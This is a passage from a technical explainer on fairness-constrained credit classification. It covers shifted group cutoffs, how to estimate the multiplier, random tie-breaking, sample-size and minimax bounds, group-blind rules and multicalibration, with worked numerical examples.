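2. It fits a model to the training sample that predicts repayment from a person's features and group. Logistic regression, a neural network or a random forest (an average of many decision trees) will do, as long as the output is a probability.
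3. It estimates the group shares by counting. If 1,200 of the 2,000 people in the calibration sample belong to group 1, then $\hat p_1 = 0.6$.
4. It computes the fitted score $\hat\eta$ of everyone in the calibration sample and measures the disparity with both cutoffs at one half. If this is within the tolerance, $t=0$. Otherwise the lender looks for the $t$ closest to zero that brings the disparity in this sample down to the tolerance.
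5. It puts $t$ and the group shares into the formula for its criterion and fixes the two cutoffs.
6. It applies the cutoffs to the test sample and measures the error and the disparity there.

If the disparity in the test sample is too large, the lender can't just adjust $t$ until the disparity is acceptable. That would turn the test sample into a second calibration sample, and the lender would need new records to test the adjusted rule.

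In theory, step 2 should produce the most accurate probabilities the lender can get, and the later steps should handle fairness. Chzhen and colleagues instead shortlisted all the model settings that reached at least 90% of the best accuracy and picked the one with the smallest disparity. A lender that is going to shift its cutoffs anyway has little reason to do this, since the shift can remove a disparity but can't restore information missing from the scores.

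Errors in the group shares do little harm. Suppose the lender sampled equal numbers from both groups and forgot that group 1 makes up 60% of its applicants. In the example with uniform scores, its cutoffs would be 0.60 and 0.40 instead of 0.58 and 0.38. The selection rates would still be equal, because step 4 equalises them whatever the shares, and the lender would make only 5 more mistakes per 10,000 decisions.

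### Keeping the calibration sample apart

If a lender trains on all the records and calibrates on the same people, instead of setting aside a fifth of the records to estimate one number, the corrected classifier can end up less fair than the uncorrected one. Denis and colleagues found this in an experiment with random forests on 5,000 artificial people in six classes, repeated 30 times. They also found the split important for accuracy.

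A flexible model partly memorises the people it trains on. In an extreme case, it gives a score of 0.9 to everyone in the training sample who repaid and 0.1 to everyone who didn't, but scores new applicants accurately. In the uniform example, 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 0 repay, so the training sample shows a gap of 20 percentage points and has no borderline applicants. To close this gap, the lender has to raise $t$ to 0.32, which raises group 1's cutoff to 0.77 and lowers group 0's to 0.10, where some of group 0's defaulters get loans. Among new applicants, these cutoffs approve 29% of group 1 and 88% of group 0. The gap is now 58 points in favour of group 0, whereas before the adjustment it was 25 points in favour of group 1.

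Chzhen and colleagues nevertheless reused the training data in their main experiments, because the datasets were small and a split would have weakened the model. They argued that the first step estimates how the label depends on a person's features and group, while the second estimates how features and groups are distributed. They acknowledged that their theory doesn't cover this reuse. Their argument is also incomplete, because the second step uses the fitted scores, which memorisation distorts. Still, their corrected random forests were fairer than the uncorrected ones on all five datasets. Reuse therefore doesn't always fail, but a lender can't tell from the training sample when it has.

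A lender with few records can do better with cross-fitting. The lender divides the records into five parts, scores each part with a model trained on the other four, and calibrates on all the scores together. Every record is then used for both training and calibration, but nobody's score comes from a model trained on that person's outcome.

### Which criteria need labels

Demographic parity needs no labels in the calibration sample, because a selection rate is the fraction of applicants approved. The sample can therefore include people the lender turned down, whose repayment nobody can observe. It should include them, because the criterion compares rates among all applicants and a file of past loans contains only the approved ones. Bad scores make the lender's decisions less accurate, but the measured disparity is still correct.

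The other criteria depend on who would repay. If the lender knows the outcomes, it can count approvals among the people who repaid. If it doesn't, it can use the scores instead. Chzhen and colleagues estimate the true positive rate in group $a$ as

$$\frac{\sum_{i} \hat\eta_i\, f_i}{\sum_{i} \hat\eta_i},$$

where both sums run over the people in the group and $f_i$ is 1 for those the rule approves. Someone with a score of 0.7 counts as seven tenths of a good borrower. For predictive equality the weights are $1-\hat\eta_i$, and equalized odds uses both versions. So no criterion strictly requires labels at this stage.

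Without labels, however, errors in the scores carry over into the estimated rates. Suppose the model overrates the weakest applicants in group 0. The formula then overestimates the number of good borrowers among those refused, so the estimated true positive rate for group 0 is too low, and the lender lowers that group's cutoff too far. With labels, the lender could detect the mistake. But unlabelled records are usually easier to get, and adding more of them helps. In an experiment on the Adult data, a set of American census records used to predict who earns more than \$50,000, Chzhen and colleagues kept the labelled sample at a tenth of the records and added unlabelled ones. The average gap in true positive rates fell from 0.06 with no extra records to 0.04 with eight tenths of the data added.

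A group-blind rule needs a second model, fitted to the training sample, for the probability $q(x)$ that a person belongs to group 1.

### Twenty applicants

A calibration sample small enough to work through by hand shows what changes when the lender has a list of people instead of a smooth distribution. It has ten applicants from each group, with these scores:

| | Scores |
|---|---|
| Group 1 | .90 .80 .70 .65 .60 .55 .45 .40 .30 .20 |
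| Group 0 | .75 .60 .52 .46 .44 .38 .35 .30 .20 .10 |

The groups are equal in size, so under demographic parity the cutoffs are simply $0.5+t$ for group 1 and $0.5-t$ for group 0. As $t$ rises from zero, decisions change one person at a time:

| $t$ | Approved (group 1, group 0) | Disparity | Expected accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.04 | 6, 3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| between 0.04 and 0.05 | 6, 4 | 0.2 | 0.004 |
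| 0.05 to 0.06 | 5, 4 | 0.1 | 0.009 |
| between 0.06 and 0.10 | 5, 5 | 0 | 0.015 |

Just above $t=0.04$, the applicant from group 0 with a score of 0.46 gets a loan, which adds 0.08 expected mistakes. At $t=0.05$, the applicant from group 1 with a score of 0.55 loses a loan, which adds 0.10. Just above $t=0.06$, the applicant with a score of 0.44 gets a loan, which adds 0.12. These three changes add 0.30 expected mistakes among 20 people, or 0.015 per decision.

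In the uniform example, the disparity fell in a straight line and the lender could match any tolerance exactly. Here it falls in steps of 0.1 because each person is a tenth of a group, so no choice of $t$ gives a disparity of 0.05.

### Searching for the multiplier

Zeng and colleagues find $t$ by bisection. The lender starts with an interval that must contain the answer and tries its midpoint. If the disparity there is still above the tolerance, it keeps the upper half of the interval, and otherwise the lower half. For the twenty applicants the interval runs from 0 to 0.5, the share of each group. With a tolerance of 0.05, the search begins like this:

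| $t$ tried | Approved (group 1, group 0) | Disparity | Interval kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2500 | 2, 8 | −0.6 | 0 to 0.2500 |
| 0.1250 | 4, 6 | −0.2 | 0 to 0.1250 |
| 0.0625 | 5, 5 | 0 | 0 to 0.0625 |
| 0.0313 | 6, 3 | 0.3 | 0.0313 to 0.0625 |
| 0.0469 | 6, 4 | 0.2 | 0.0469 to 0.0625 |
| 0.0547 | 5, 4 | 0.1 | 0.0547 to 0.0625 |

The interval narrows around 0.06, where the disparity jumps from 0.1 to 0. If the lender stops there and uses the upper end of the interval, the disparity is 0, which is within its tolerance.

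Bisection is the natural choice when there is one multiplier and the rule may use the group. It works in any sample, even with poor scores, because raising $t$ can only take loans away from group 1 and give loans to group 0. With a group-blind rule, a bad enough estimate of $q(x)$ can make the measured gap widen as $t$ rises, so the lender should check a range of values of $t$.

The printed algorithm for the search has three errors that need correcting before it is coded. It computes the midpoint of the interval as half the difference of the ends instead of half their sum. When the disparity is too large, it replaces the upper end of the interval with the midpoint, but it should replace the lower end. To estimate the disparity, it divides each group's selection rate by the group's share, but the lender should subtract one rate from the other without dividing. The algorithm also uses a single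 dataset for both fitting and calibration, so the lender has to split the data between the two.

A lender that hasn't settled on a tolerance may want to see the whole trade-off curve. Zeng and colleagues raise $t$ in fixed steps until the disparity changes sign and record the result at each step. Steps that are too large skip some of the available rules. With steps of 0.02, for example, the disparity among the twenty applicants goes from 0.3 directly to 0.1. Each person's decision changes at no more than one value of $t$, which the lender can compute from the score and the group share. The lender can instead get the exact curve by sorting these values and changing one decision at a time, which a computer does almost instantly even for 10,000 people.

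Chzhen and colleagues search for the $t$ between −2 and 2 that gives the smallest disparity in the sample, since a disparity of exactly zero may not be attainable. The interval is much wider than necessary, but the extra computation is trivial with one multiplier. With several multipliers, a grid search quickly becomes impractical, because 100 values per multiplier make 10,000 combinations for two multipliers and 10 billion for five.

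### Minimising the dual

For several groups, several classes or equalized odds, the lender does better to minimise the dual function $H$, replacing expectations with averages over the calibration sample. On a sample, $H$ consists of straight pieces joined at kinks. For the twenty applicants and a tolerance of 0.05, its slope is −0.25 up to $t=0.04$, then −0.15, then −0.05, and becomes +0.05 at $t=0.06$, which is therefore the minimum. For exact parity, $H$ is flat at its minimum between $t=0.06$ and $t=0.10$. Every value in between gives the same decisions for these twenty applicants, and the midpoint, 0.08, keeps both cutoffs well away from any applicant's score.

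The fastest solvers rely on derivatives, which $H$ lacks at its kinks, so Denis and colleagues smooth it. $H$ counts each person's best option. They replace this maximum with a weighted average of all the options, which gives better options much larger weights, and a temperature parameter controls how much larger. At their setting of 0.005 and with equal group shares, approval gets a weight of 12% for someone whose score is 0.01 below the cutoff and 2% for someone 0.02 below it. They then use sequential quadratic programming, which solves a series of simpler problems. They also considered the cross-entropy method, which samples many candidate multipliers and needs no smoothing, but it slows down quickly as the number of multipliers grows.

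Their weighted average isn't quite convex, so a solver could in principle stop at a false minimum. The log-sum-exp function is a convex alternative for smoothing. The lender can also skip smoothing, because minimising $H$ on a sample is a linear program, like the one behind LinearPost, and standard software solves it exactly.

Under demographic parity, the dual and bisection give the same cutoffs, apart from ties. Under criteria based on error rates, the cutoffs may differ because the dual takes its weights from the scores. It equalises the true positive rates predicted by the model, while bisection on labelled data equalises the rates the lender has observed. If the cutoffs differ noticeably, the scores are wrong for at least one group.

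For very large samples, Alabdulmohsin minimises a smoothed dual by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the multiplier after looking at one randomly chosen person. For demographic parity, when group 1 makes up 60% of applicants, the adjustments are simple:

- If the current rule approves someone from group 1, the multiplier goes up by 0.4 of a step.
- If it approves someone from group 0, the multiplier goes down by 0.6 of a step.
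- If it clearly declines the person, the multiplier stays where it is.

The multiplier's increases and decreases balance when the selection rates are equal, since $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.4 \times 0.6$. Individual values of the multiplier keep fluctuating, so the theory uses their average over the whole run. Progress slows towards the end, and halving the guaranteed distance from the minimum takes four times as many steps. A lender with 2,000 calibration records does not need this method, which is useful with millions of records or many multipliers. Alabdulmohsin used it to equalise selection rates between men and women within every racial group, with one multiplier per group.

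Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan (2025), in *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints*, combine smoothing with stochastic optimisation for problems with many limits. For each class, they compare every group with the whole population and set separate limits on being too high and too low. With 10 groups and 6 classes, demographic parity takes 120 limits and equalized odds 720. Their set-up also lets a lender cap the share of decisions that differ from its previous classifier's. The theory assumes that some rule stays strictly within every limit. Under demographic parity, such a rule exists at any positive tolerance, because giving everyone the same decision produces no disparity, but none can exist when the lender demands exact parity.

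### When people share a score

In a larger sample, the jumps caused by single people become negligible. With 5,000 people in each group, one changed decision moves the disparity by 0.0002. But jumps caused by tied scores don't shrink. A decision tree gives the same score to everyone in the same branch, and many credit scores come in whole points, so hundreds of people may have exactly the same score. If the cutoff crosses that score, the decisions for all of them change at once.

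The lender can still reach its tolerance by deciding some of these cases at random. Among the twenty applicants, the cutoff for group 0 at $t=0.06$ is 0.44, which is exactly one person's score in that group. Rejecting that person leaves a disparity of 0.1, and approving them brings it to zero. If the lender approves them with probability 1/2, the expected selection rate is 45% in group 0 and 50% in group 1, so the disparity is exactly 0.05. The expected loss of accuracy is 0.012, halfway between the losses from rejecting and approving them. Zeng and colleagues proved that this is the general form of the optimal rule when scores clump, with cutoffs as before and random decisions only for people exactly on them.

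Alabdulmohsin gives an example in which randomising reduces error much more. In lending terms, half of all applicants never repay, a third repay half the time and a sixth always repay. One group contains half of the applicants who never repay and everyone in the middle category. The other group contains the rest. Without randomising, the lender can achieve exact demographic parity only by approving everybody or nobody. Approving nobody is the better option, with an error of 1/3. By randomising, the lender can approve everyone who always repays, nobody who never does, and 70% of the middle category. Both selection rates are then 40%, and the error is 1/6, the same as with no fairness constraint. The paper gives 1/2 instead of 70%, but with that probability the selection rates would be 29% and 40%.

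Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity*, give a formula for the probability. When group 1 has the higher rate and the clump is in group 0, it is

$$\tau_0 = \frac{\pi_1 - \pi_0 - \delta}{\pi_0^{=}},$$

where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ are the shares of each group above their cutoffs and $\pi_0^{=}$ is the share of group 0 on the cutoff. For the twenty applicants this is $(0.5-0.4-0.05)/0.1 = 1/2$. A result below zero means approving nobody on the cutoff, and a result above one means approving all of them.

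People whose true scores are all 0.44 may get estimated scores between 0.435 and 0.445, so they no longer appear tied. The paper's method, FairBayes-DDP+, therefore treats everyone within a small distance of the cutoff as tied, and the distance shrinks as the sample grows.

Before settling on $t$, the method also checks for a jump in the disparity by finding the multiplier for the chosen tolerance, a slightly looser one and a slightly tighter one. If the disparity falls smoothly, the three multipliers differ. In the uniform example, tolerances of 0.09, 0.05 and 0.01 give 0.061, 0.077 and 0.092. At a jump the multipliers nearly coincide, and for the twenty applicants all three are 0.06. When the multiplier for the looser or the tighter tolerance is close enough to the original one, the method uses it instead, because it identifies the jump more reliably. In the line that computes the final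 cutoffs, the paper again leaves the 2 out of the denominator $2p_a$. This error matters here because the method searches for $t$ with the correct formula, so computing the cutoffs with the misprinted one would double both shifts.

A simpler remedy is to break the ties with noise. Denis and colleagues add a random number between 0 and 0.00001 to every estimated probability, in the calibration sample and again for each new person. If 200 applicants share a score of 0.44, the noise spreads their scores between 0.44 and 0.44001, and a cutoff in the middle of that range approves about half of them at random. But the lender has to find the cutoff very precisely. The smoothing in the same paper is 500 times as wide as the noise, so when scores are badly clumped, the lender should finish the search by bisection, to at least six decimal places.

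### The objection to lotteries

Either way, two people in the same group with the same score can get different decisions by chance. This conflicts with individual fairness, which Alabdulmohsin describes as the principle that similar individuals should receive similar treatment. Applying the principle usually requires a definition of who counts as similar, which people disagree about, but these two applicants are identical as far as the lender can tell.

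A lottery arguably treats tied applicants alike, since each has the same chance. Schools with too many applicants often fill their places this way, and most parents accept it as fairer than the alternatives. But a school can't create more places, whereas the lender often could approve everyone in the tie. Among the twenty applicants, approving the person at 0.44 outright brings the disparity to zero. Tossing a coin instead would avoid only 3 expected mistakes per 1,000 decisions, which is a weak reason to give an applicant for deciding by chance.

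Another reply is that any cutoff is arbitrary. An applicant with a score of 0.441 gets a loan and one with 0.439 doesn't, but a model trained on a different sample might have ranked them the other way round. Alabdulmohsin's rule raises the probability of approval gradually from 0 to 1 over a narrow band of scores, about half a percentage point wide in the paper's experiments, so that people with nearly equal scores have nearly equal chances. However, this exposes more people to chance, and those who object to the lottery are unlikely to welcome a larger one.

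Group thresholds depart further from equal treatment than the lottery does. At $t=0.06$ the lender rejects an applicant from group 1 with a 55% chance of repaying and approves one from group 0 with a 46% chance. Someone who accepts that for the sake of equal selection rates has little reason to object to a coin toss between two people with the same score. This is a good reply to someone who defends group thresholds, but it won't persuade someone who objects to both.

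If the lender draws a new random number for every application, a refused applicant can apply again. When each application has a 1/2 probability of approval, someone who applies three times has an 87.5% chance of getting a loan. The lender can easily avoid this by drawing once per person and keeping the result. Chzhen and colleagues suggest deterministic noise, which the lender could compute from a customer number so that the same person always gets the same answer. Even then, American credit law entitles refused applicants to specific reasons, and a lender would struggle to explain that an applicant lost a draw.

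It is better to start with fewer ties. Many come from rounding and disappear if the lender uses the model's unrounded output. A forest of many trees also produces far more distinct scores than a single tree. If a small clump remains and the tolerance is positive, the lender can usually approve all of it or none of it and stay within the limit. A large clump can make this impossible. If a fifth of group 0 shares one score, approving all of them may move the disparity from +0.10 to −0.10, and both are outside a tolerance of 0.05. The lender must then either draw lots or move to a different pair of cutoffs and accept more mistakes.

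## How far the estimated rule can be off

A lender that works from estimates can get the multiplier or the scores wrong. An error in the multiplier puts the cutoffs in the wrong places, so the disparity misses its target. If the scores are wrong, the wrong people end up above the cutoffs and the lender makes more mistakes than it has to.

Either error can occur without the other. Suppose the lender with uniform scores knows every repayment probability but uses a multiplier of 0.12 instead of 0.096. Its cutoffs are then 0.60 and 0.35, and group 0's approval rate is 6 percentage points higher than group 1's. No rule with that gap makes fewer mistakes, but the lender wanted equal approval rates. Now suppose the scores are random numbers and the lender calibrates its cutoffs on a huge sample. The approval rates are then equal, but the lender's decisions are no better than coin tosses.

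### A limit on disparity that holds for any score

For demographic parity, Denis and colleagues proved that the expected disparity of their estimated rule satisfies

$$E\,|D(\hat f)| \;\le\; \delta + \frac{C}{\sqrt N},$$

where $N$ is the number of people in the calibration sample. The constant $C$ depends only on the number of classes and the smaller group's share. The bound holds for any model and any population, however bad the scores are, provided the lender keeps the calibration sample separate and adds a little noise to the scores to break ties.

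The scores don't have to be accurate, because the lender only needs to know what share of each group scores above a given cutoff. The scoring formula is fixed after training, and the calibration sample is drawn at random from the population the formula will score. The share of the sample above a cutoff is therefore close to the true share, just as an opinion poll is close to the true vote. The largest error over all possible cutoffs also shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, so the lender can look at the data before choosing a cutoff.

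A second theorem in the same paper gives a guarantee that holds with high probability instead of on average. Either the uncorrected classifier is well within the tolerance and the lender doesn't change it, or the disparity falls in a band around the tolerance. The constants are very loose. With two classes, 95% certainty and 400 people from the smaller group in the sample, the band extends 1.4 on either side of the tolerance, although a disparity can't exceed 1. To shrink that to 0.05, the lender would need about 330,000 people from the smaller group.

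### How many people the lender needs

A direct calculation gives a more useful answer. The lender picks cutoffs that equalise the approval rates in its sample, so the true rates differ by the sampling error. If $r$ is the common approval rate and the sample has $n_1$ and $n_0$ people from the two groups, the standard deviation of the true gap is about

$$\sqrt{r(1-r)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_0}\right)}.$$

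In the example, $r = 0.525$. A sample of 1,000 has 600 people from group 1 and 400 from group 0, so the standard error of the gap between the groups' rates is 0.032. A lender that finds exact parity in its sample can therefore expect a true gap of up to about 6 percentage points (two standard errors) in either direction.

For equality of opportunity, only the people who would repay count. There are 360 of them in group 1 and 160 in group 0, and the standard deviation rises to 0.042. The true gap stays within these limits 95% of the time:

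| Calibration sample | Approval rates | True positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.3 points | 8.3 points |
| 2,000 | 4.5 points | 5.9 points |
| 10,000 | 2.0 points | 2.6 points |
| 40,000 | 1.0 point | 1.3 points |

Halving the error takes four times as many people. Keeping the gap in approval rates within one percentage point takes about 40,000 people, and keeping the gap in true positive rates within one point takes about 69,000.

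A simulation by Zeng and colleagues roughly matches this arithmetic. It had two groups of equal size, and the best fair rule approved half of each, so the formula predicts an average gap of about $0.8/\sqrt n$. With 1,600 people, the predicted and measured averages were both 0.020. With 12,800 people, the measured average was 0.010, slightly more than the predicted 0.007.

The error depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. If group 0 made up only 5% of applicants, a sample of 1,000 would include 50 of its members, and the standard deviation for approval rates would be 0.071. The lender would need about 190,000 people to get within one point. If it sampled equal numbers from each group separately, about 36,000 would be enough, as long as it took the group shares in the formula from its full list of applicants.

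### When the disparity itself depends on the score

The guarantee that holds for any score doesn't extend to equality of opportunity with unlabelled data. In that case the scores replace the missing labels, so they affect the measured disparity. Chzhen and colleagues therefore have to assume that the score's average error goes to zero as the training sample grows.

Suppose the model underestimates everyone's repayment probability in group 0 by five percentage points (with a floor of zero), while its scores for group 1 are correct. Even with unlimited unlabelled calibration data, the lender would choose cutoffs that appear to approve 71.9% of the good borrowers in each group but actually approve 68.7% of those in group 0. The lender can't detect this gap from unlabelled data.

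If the scores are accurate, however, they are better than labels, because labels add the randomness of who happened to repay. With 1,000 people, the standard deviation of the gap in true positive rates is 0.027 using true scores, compared with 0.042 using labels.

Under demographic parity, the same five-point bias does almost no harm. The lender finds a multiplier of 0.12, which puts the cutoffs at 0.60 for group 1 and 0.35 for group 0. Since everyone in group 0 is five points better than their score, their effective cutoff is 0.40. Half of each group gets a loan, and the lender makes only 5 more mistakes per 10,000 than with perfect scores. The harm is small because the bias doesn't change the ranking of applicants within group 0, and the search for the multiplier offsets most of its remaining effect.

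### What the score's errors cost

Comparing the estimated rule's error with that of the best fair rule can mislead, because a rule that breaks the limit may make fewer mistakes than any rule that keeps it. A lender that wants exact parity but ends up with cutoffs of 0.564 and 0.404 makes 43 fewer mistakes per 10,000 than it should, with a disparity of 0.05. Denis and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues both correct for this by charging for the excess disparity at the optimal multiplier:

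$$\text{loss} = \big[R(\hat f) - R(f^*)\big] + t\,\big[D(\hat f) - \delta\big],$$

where $f^*$ is the fair Bayes classifier and group 1 has the higher approval rate. In this case the charge is $0.096 \times 0.05 = 0.0048$, and the loss comes to 0.0005. It can never be negative. It also has a simple interpretation. Each applicant whose decision differs from the optimal one contributes twice the distance between their score and their group's optimal cutoff.

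The accuracy bound of Denis and colleagues limits the expected loss to a constant times the sum of four terms:

- The average error of the estimated scores. This is the only term that depends on the labelled training data.
- The average error in the group shares, which is of order $1/\sqrt N$.
- A term of order $\log N/\sqrt N$ for the noise in the measured disparity.
- The size of the random noise that breaks ties, which is negligible in practice.

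As both samples grow, the rule's error and disparity approach those of the fair Bayes classifier, provided the scores approach the true probabilities. If the scores don't, the disparity still approaches the intended level, but the rule keeps making more mistakes than the fair Bayes classifier.

The bound improves when the scores are spread smoothly, without too many people close to any cutoff. The errors then enter as squares, because a smaller error in the cutoff affects fewer people and adds less loss for each of them. A cutoff that is off by 0.01 affects only people within 0.01 of the right place, and each wrong decision there adds at most 0.02 to the loss. This version of the bound uses the largest error in the scores instead of the average one. In the example, missing exact parity by $d$ produces a loss of exactly $0.192\,d^2$. With 1,000 people, a miss of one standard deviation produces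 2 mistakes per 10,000.

Errors in the scores are usually the greater problem, since they shrink more slowly. If the only assumption is that the repayment probability changes gradually with the features, the average error of a good estimator falls as $n^{-1/(2+d)}$, where $n$ is the size of the training sample and $d$ now stands for the number of features. Halving the error takes 32 times as many labelled records with three features, and 4,096 times as many with ten. The error of a logistic regression falls much faster if its formula is right, but if the formula is wrong, some error remains however large the sample is.

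### When finding the thresholds is the hard part

Those results describe one method. To find out whether a better one could exist, Zeng and colleagues derived a minimax lower bound for demographic parity. This is the loss that even the best method must suffer on the least favourable population of a given kind. When the limit is binding, the bound is a constant times

$$n^{-\frac{(\gamma+1)\beta}{2\beta+d}} \;+\; n^{-\frac{\gamma+1}{2\gamma}}.$$

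Here $\beta$ measures how smoothly the repayment probability varies with the features. The share of people within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the cutoffs is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^\gamma$, so a larger $\gamma$ means fewer people are close to them. For uniform scores, $\gamma = 1$.

The left-hand term comes from estimating the scores and also appears in ordinary classification. The right-hand term comes from estimating the thresholds and dominates only when $\gamma > 1 + d/(2\beta)$. With three features and $\beta = 1$, that means $\gamma > 2.5$. At $\gamma = 1$ the terms are $n^{-0.4}$ and $n^{-1}$, so estimating the thresholds adds almost nothing to the error. At $\gamma = 3$ they are $n^{-0.8}$ and $n^{-0.67}$, so estimating the thresholds adds more error than estimating the scores.

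A large $\gamma$ makes the multiplier harder to estimate, although it normally makes classification easier. When few applicants are near the cutoffs, a small error in someone's score rarely changes the decision, but the disparity also barely moves as the lender varies $t$. This makes it hard to tell where the disparity crosses the tolerance. Sampling noise of size $n^{-1/2}$ in the disparity becomes an error of about $n^{-1/(2\gamma)}$ in the multiplier. For $n = 1{,}000$, that error is on the order of 0.03 when $\gamma = 1$ and 0.3 when $\gamma = 3$.

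The extra term disappears when the Bayes classifier already meets the limit, because the cutoffs are then one half and the lender doesn't need to estimate them. It also disappears when the disparity jumps across the tolerance at a single value of $t$, because a jump is easy to locate even in noisy data. Such a jump happens if many people share a score.

FairBayes-DDP+ also has to handle tied scores, so it treats people as tied if their scores are within a small distance of the cutoff, called the offset. Without the offset, when many people are tied at the cutoff, errors in the model's scores would determine which of them get approved, and a larger sample wouldn't help. The offset has to be larger than the typical error of the scores so that it covers the whole tied group.

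Zeng and colleagues proved that, with a suitable offset, the disparity exceeds the tolerance by at most order $n^{-1/2}$, with any probability the lender chooses. They also proved that the method reaches the minimax rate, meaning that no other method's loss can shrink faster in the worst case. In their simulations, a larger offset reduced the disparity faster as the sample grew, but the loss fell more slowly because more people who weren't really tied went into the lottery.

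### Keeping the limit with a chosen probability

All these results allow the disparity to end up slightly above the tolerance. A lender that calibrates to exactly its tolerance exceeds it about half the time. That may be acceptable for an internal target but not for a legal limit. Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, showed how to stay within the limit with a probability chosen in advance. Their guarantee holds for any population and any sample size large enough for the tolerance.

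The method subtracts a safety margin $\epsilon$ from the tolerance $\delta$, so the lender searches for the multiplier as before but brings the disparity in the calibration sample down to $\delta - \epsilon$. The margin is large enough that, with the chosen probability, the sample disparity is within $\epsilon$ of the true disparity for every value of the multiplier at once. The guarantee therefore still holds after the lender searches for the best multiplier. The guarantee also requires a tolerance of at least twice the margin.

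The margin given by the proof is too large to be practical. For demographic parity, with 95% certainty and 1,000 people, it is about 17. Reducing it to 0.05 would take nearly 120 million people. Almost all of the margin comes from a term with a factor of 72, and Hou and Zhang say they weren't looking for the tightest margin.

When each group has a single cutoff, the lender can drop that term altogether. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a classical bound on the difference between a sample's distribution and the true one, covers all possible cutoffs by itself. The margin becomes

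$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\xi)}{2n_1}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\xi)}{2n_0}},$$

where $\xi$ is the accepted probability of failure. At $\xi = 0.05$ this is 0.134 for 1,000 people and 0.021 for 40,000. For equality of opportunity the same formula holds with $n_1$ and $n_0$ counting only the people in each group who repaid.

The normal approximation used for the table gives a smaller margin, 0.053 for 1,000 people and 0.008 for 40,000. It is accurate at these sample sizes, though it isn't a proof. With 1,000 people, the margin is larger than a tolerance of five points, so even a lender that aimed for exact parity would stay within it only 88% of the time.

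Being more certain of meeting the tolerance also reduces accuracy. With a tolerance of 0.05 and 40,000 people, a lender using the normal approximation aims for 0.042 and makes 6 more mistakes per 10,000 than the fair Bayes classifier. If it uses the proven margin, it aims for 0.029 and makes 17 more than the fair Bayes classifier. The increase is roughly the multiplier times the margin, because the lender is operating at a tighter tolerance than it needs. The corresponding term in Hou and Zhang's error bound has the same form.

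The paper's experiments used a much smaller margin than the proven one, about 0.07 for 1,000 calibration records. One simulation tested equality of opportunity with a tolerance of 0.08, repeated 100 times on fresh data. When the rule could use group membership, the disparity was below 0.078 in 95% of the runs. An ordinary plug-in rule targets the tolerance itself, without a margin, and computes the disparity from fitted weights instead of counting approvals. Its disparity averaged 0.112, with a 95th percentile of 0.252. The plug-in rule's error rate was slightly lower, at 17.9% against 18.3%.

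The smaller margin carries no guarantee, and it wasn't always enough. Without the group, the 95th percentile in the same simulation was 0.091, and on the Adult data it exceeded the tolerance at every setting. Some of the excess may be noise in the test, since only about 600 of the 5,000 simulated test cases were people from the smaller group with a positive label.

### What group-blindness adds

A rule that is not allowed to use group membership needs a larger multiplier. In the running example, exact demographic parity requires a multiplier of 0.096 with separate thresholds for each group, 0.152 when the lender knows only the score and the branch, and 0.384 when it knows only the score. When the features are less informative about the group, each changed decision narrows the gap less, so the lender has to accept more mistakes for each unit of disparity removed.

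With group thresholds under demographic parity, the multiplier can't exceed the smaller group's share. Without the group, the only general limit is $1/\delta$. At a binding limit the disparity $E[wf]$ equals $\delta$, and the lender approves only people for whom $2\eta - 1$ is at least $tw$. Therefore

$$t\,\delta = E[t\,w\,f] \;\le\; E[(2\eta-1)\,f] \;\le\; 1.$$

For a tolerance of $\delta = 0.05$, this bound allows a multiplier of up to 20. Hou and Zhang proved for equality of opportunity that the multiplier reaches the order of $1/\delta$ in some populations where the features carry very little information about the group.

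A large multiplier also magnifies every estimation error. Their bound on the extra error, compared with the best rule of the same type, has the form

$$t\,\epsilon + e_\eta^{\,1+\gamma} + (t\,e_w)^{1+\gamma},$$

up to a constant, where $e_\eta$ is the largest error in the score and $e_w$ the largest error in the weight $w$. A group-blind lender has to predict the group, so $e_w$ is larger than for a lender that can look it up. An error in the predicted group can even give the weight the wrong sign, in which case the correction moves that person's cutoff the wrong way. The guarantee on disparity then requires a somewhat larger tolerance as well.

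The simulation shows both effects. These are error rates under equality of opportunity:

| | Tolerance 0.20 | Tolerance 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| Group-aware, best possible | 15.5% | 16.1% |
| Group-aware, estimated | 17.0% | 18.3% |
| Group-blind, best possible | 21.7% | 26.3% |
| Group-blind, estimated | 25.3% | 31.2% |

Tightening the fairness tolerance raises the lowest possible error by 0.6 percentage points when the rule uses group membership and by 4.6 points when it doesn't. At the tighter tolerance, estimating the rule adds a further 2.2 points of error with group membership and 4.9 without it.

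A better algorithm can't remove this penalty. Xian and Zhao found that the error of their method grows in proportion to $1/\delta$, and Hou and Zhang proved that the same is true of every method in the worst case. Once the tolerance is smaller than the typical error in predicting the group, the extra error is no longer small for some populations. A lender that must decide without access to applicants' groups, and whose features reveal little about them, would do better to choose a looser tolerance than to search for a better method.

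These are worst-case results, and in the group-aware case the upper and lower bounds don't match. The proven lower bound is the same as for classification with no fairness limit, but the upper bound has an extra term, $t\,\epsilon$. Hou and Zhang conjecture that this term is unavoidable.

### When an imperfect score is good enough

Lenders never have the true probabilities, but a weaker property of the score may be enough. One candidate is calibration within groups, which means that in each group, people with a given score repay at exactly that rate.

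If this holds, the lender can treat the score and the group as the only features it has. The score is then the true probability given those features, and the derivation applies. Shifted cutoffs give the fewest mistakes of any rule that uses only the score and the group. The disparity computed from unlabelled data is also correct, because the scores of the people above any cutoff add up to the number of good borrowers among them. The five-point bias in group 0 violated this condition.

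A calibrated score can still be nearly useless. In the uniform example, a model that gives 0.6 to everyone in group 1 and 0.4 to everyone in group 0 is perfectly calibrated within each group. The most accurate rule with equal approval rates is then to lend to everyone, which is right 52% of the time, compared with 70% for the rule based on individual scores.

Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, is a stricter condition that requires the score to be right on average within many overlapping sets of people, such as those with long-standing jobs. Suppose that half of the people in group 0 with a score of 0.4 have held their job for years and repay with probability 0.6, while the rest repay with probability 0.2. The score is calibrated within the group, since their average repayment probability is 0.4, but not among those with steady jobs. A multicalibrated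 score would have to differ between the two kinds of applicant.

Formally, let $c(x)$ be 1 for people in the set and 0 for everyone else. The score is multicalibrated up to an error $\kappa$ if, for every set on the list,

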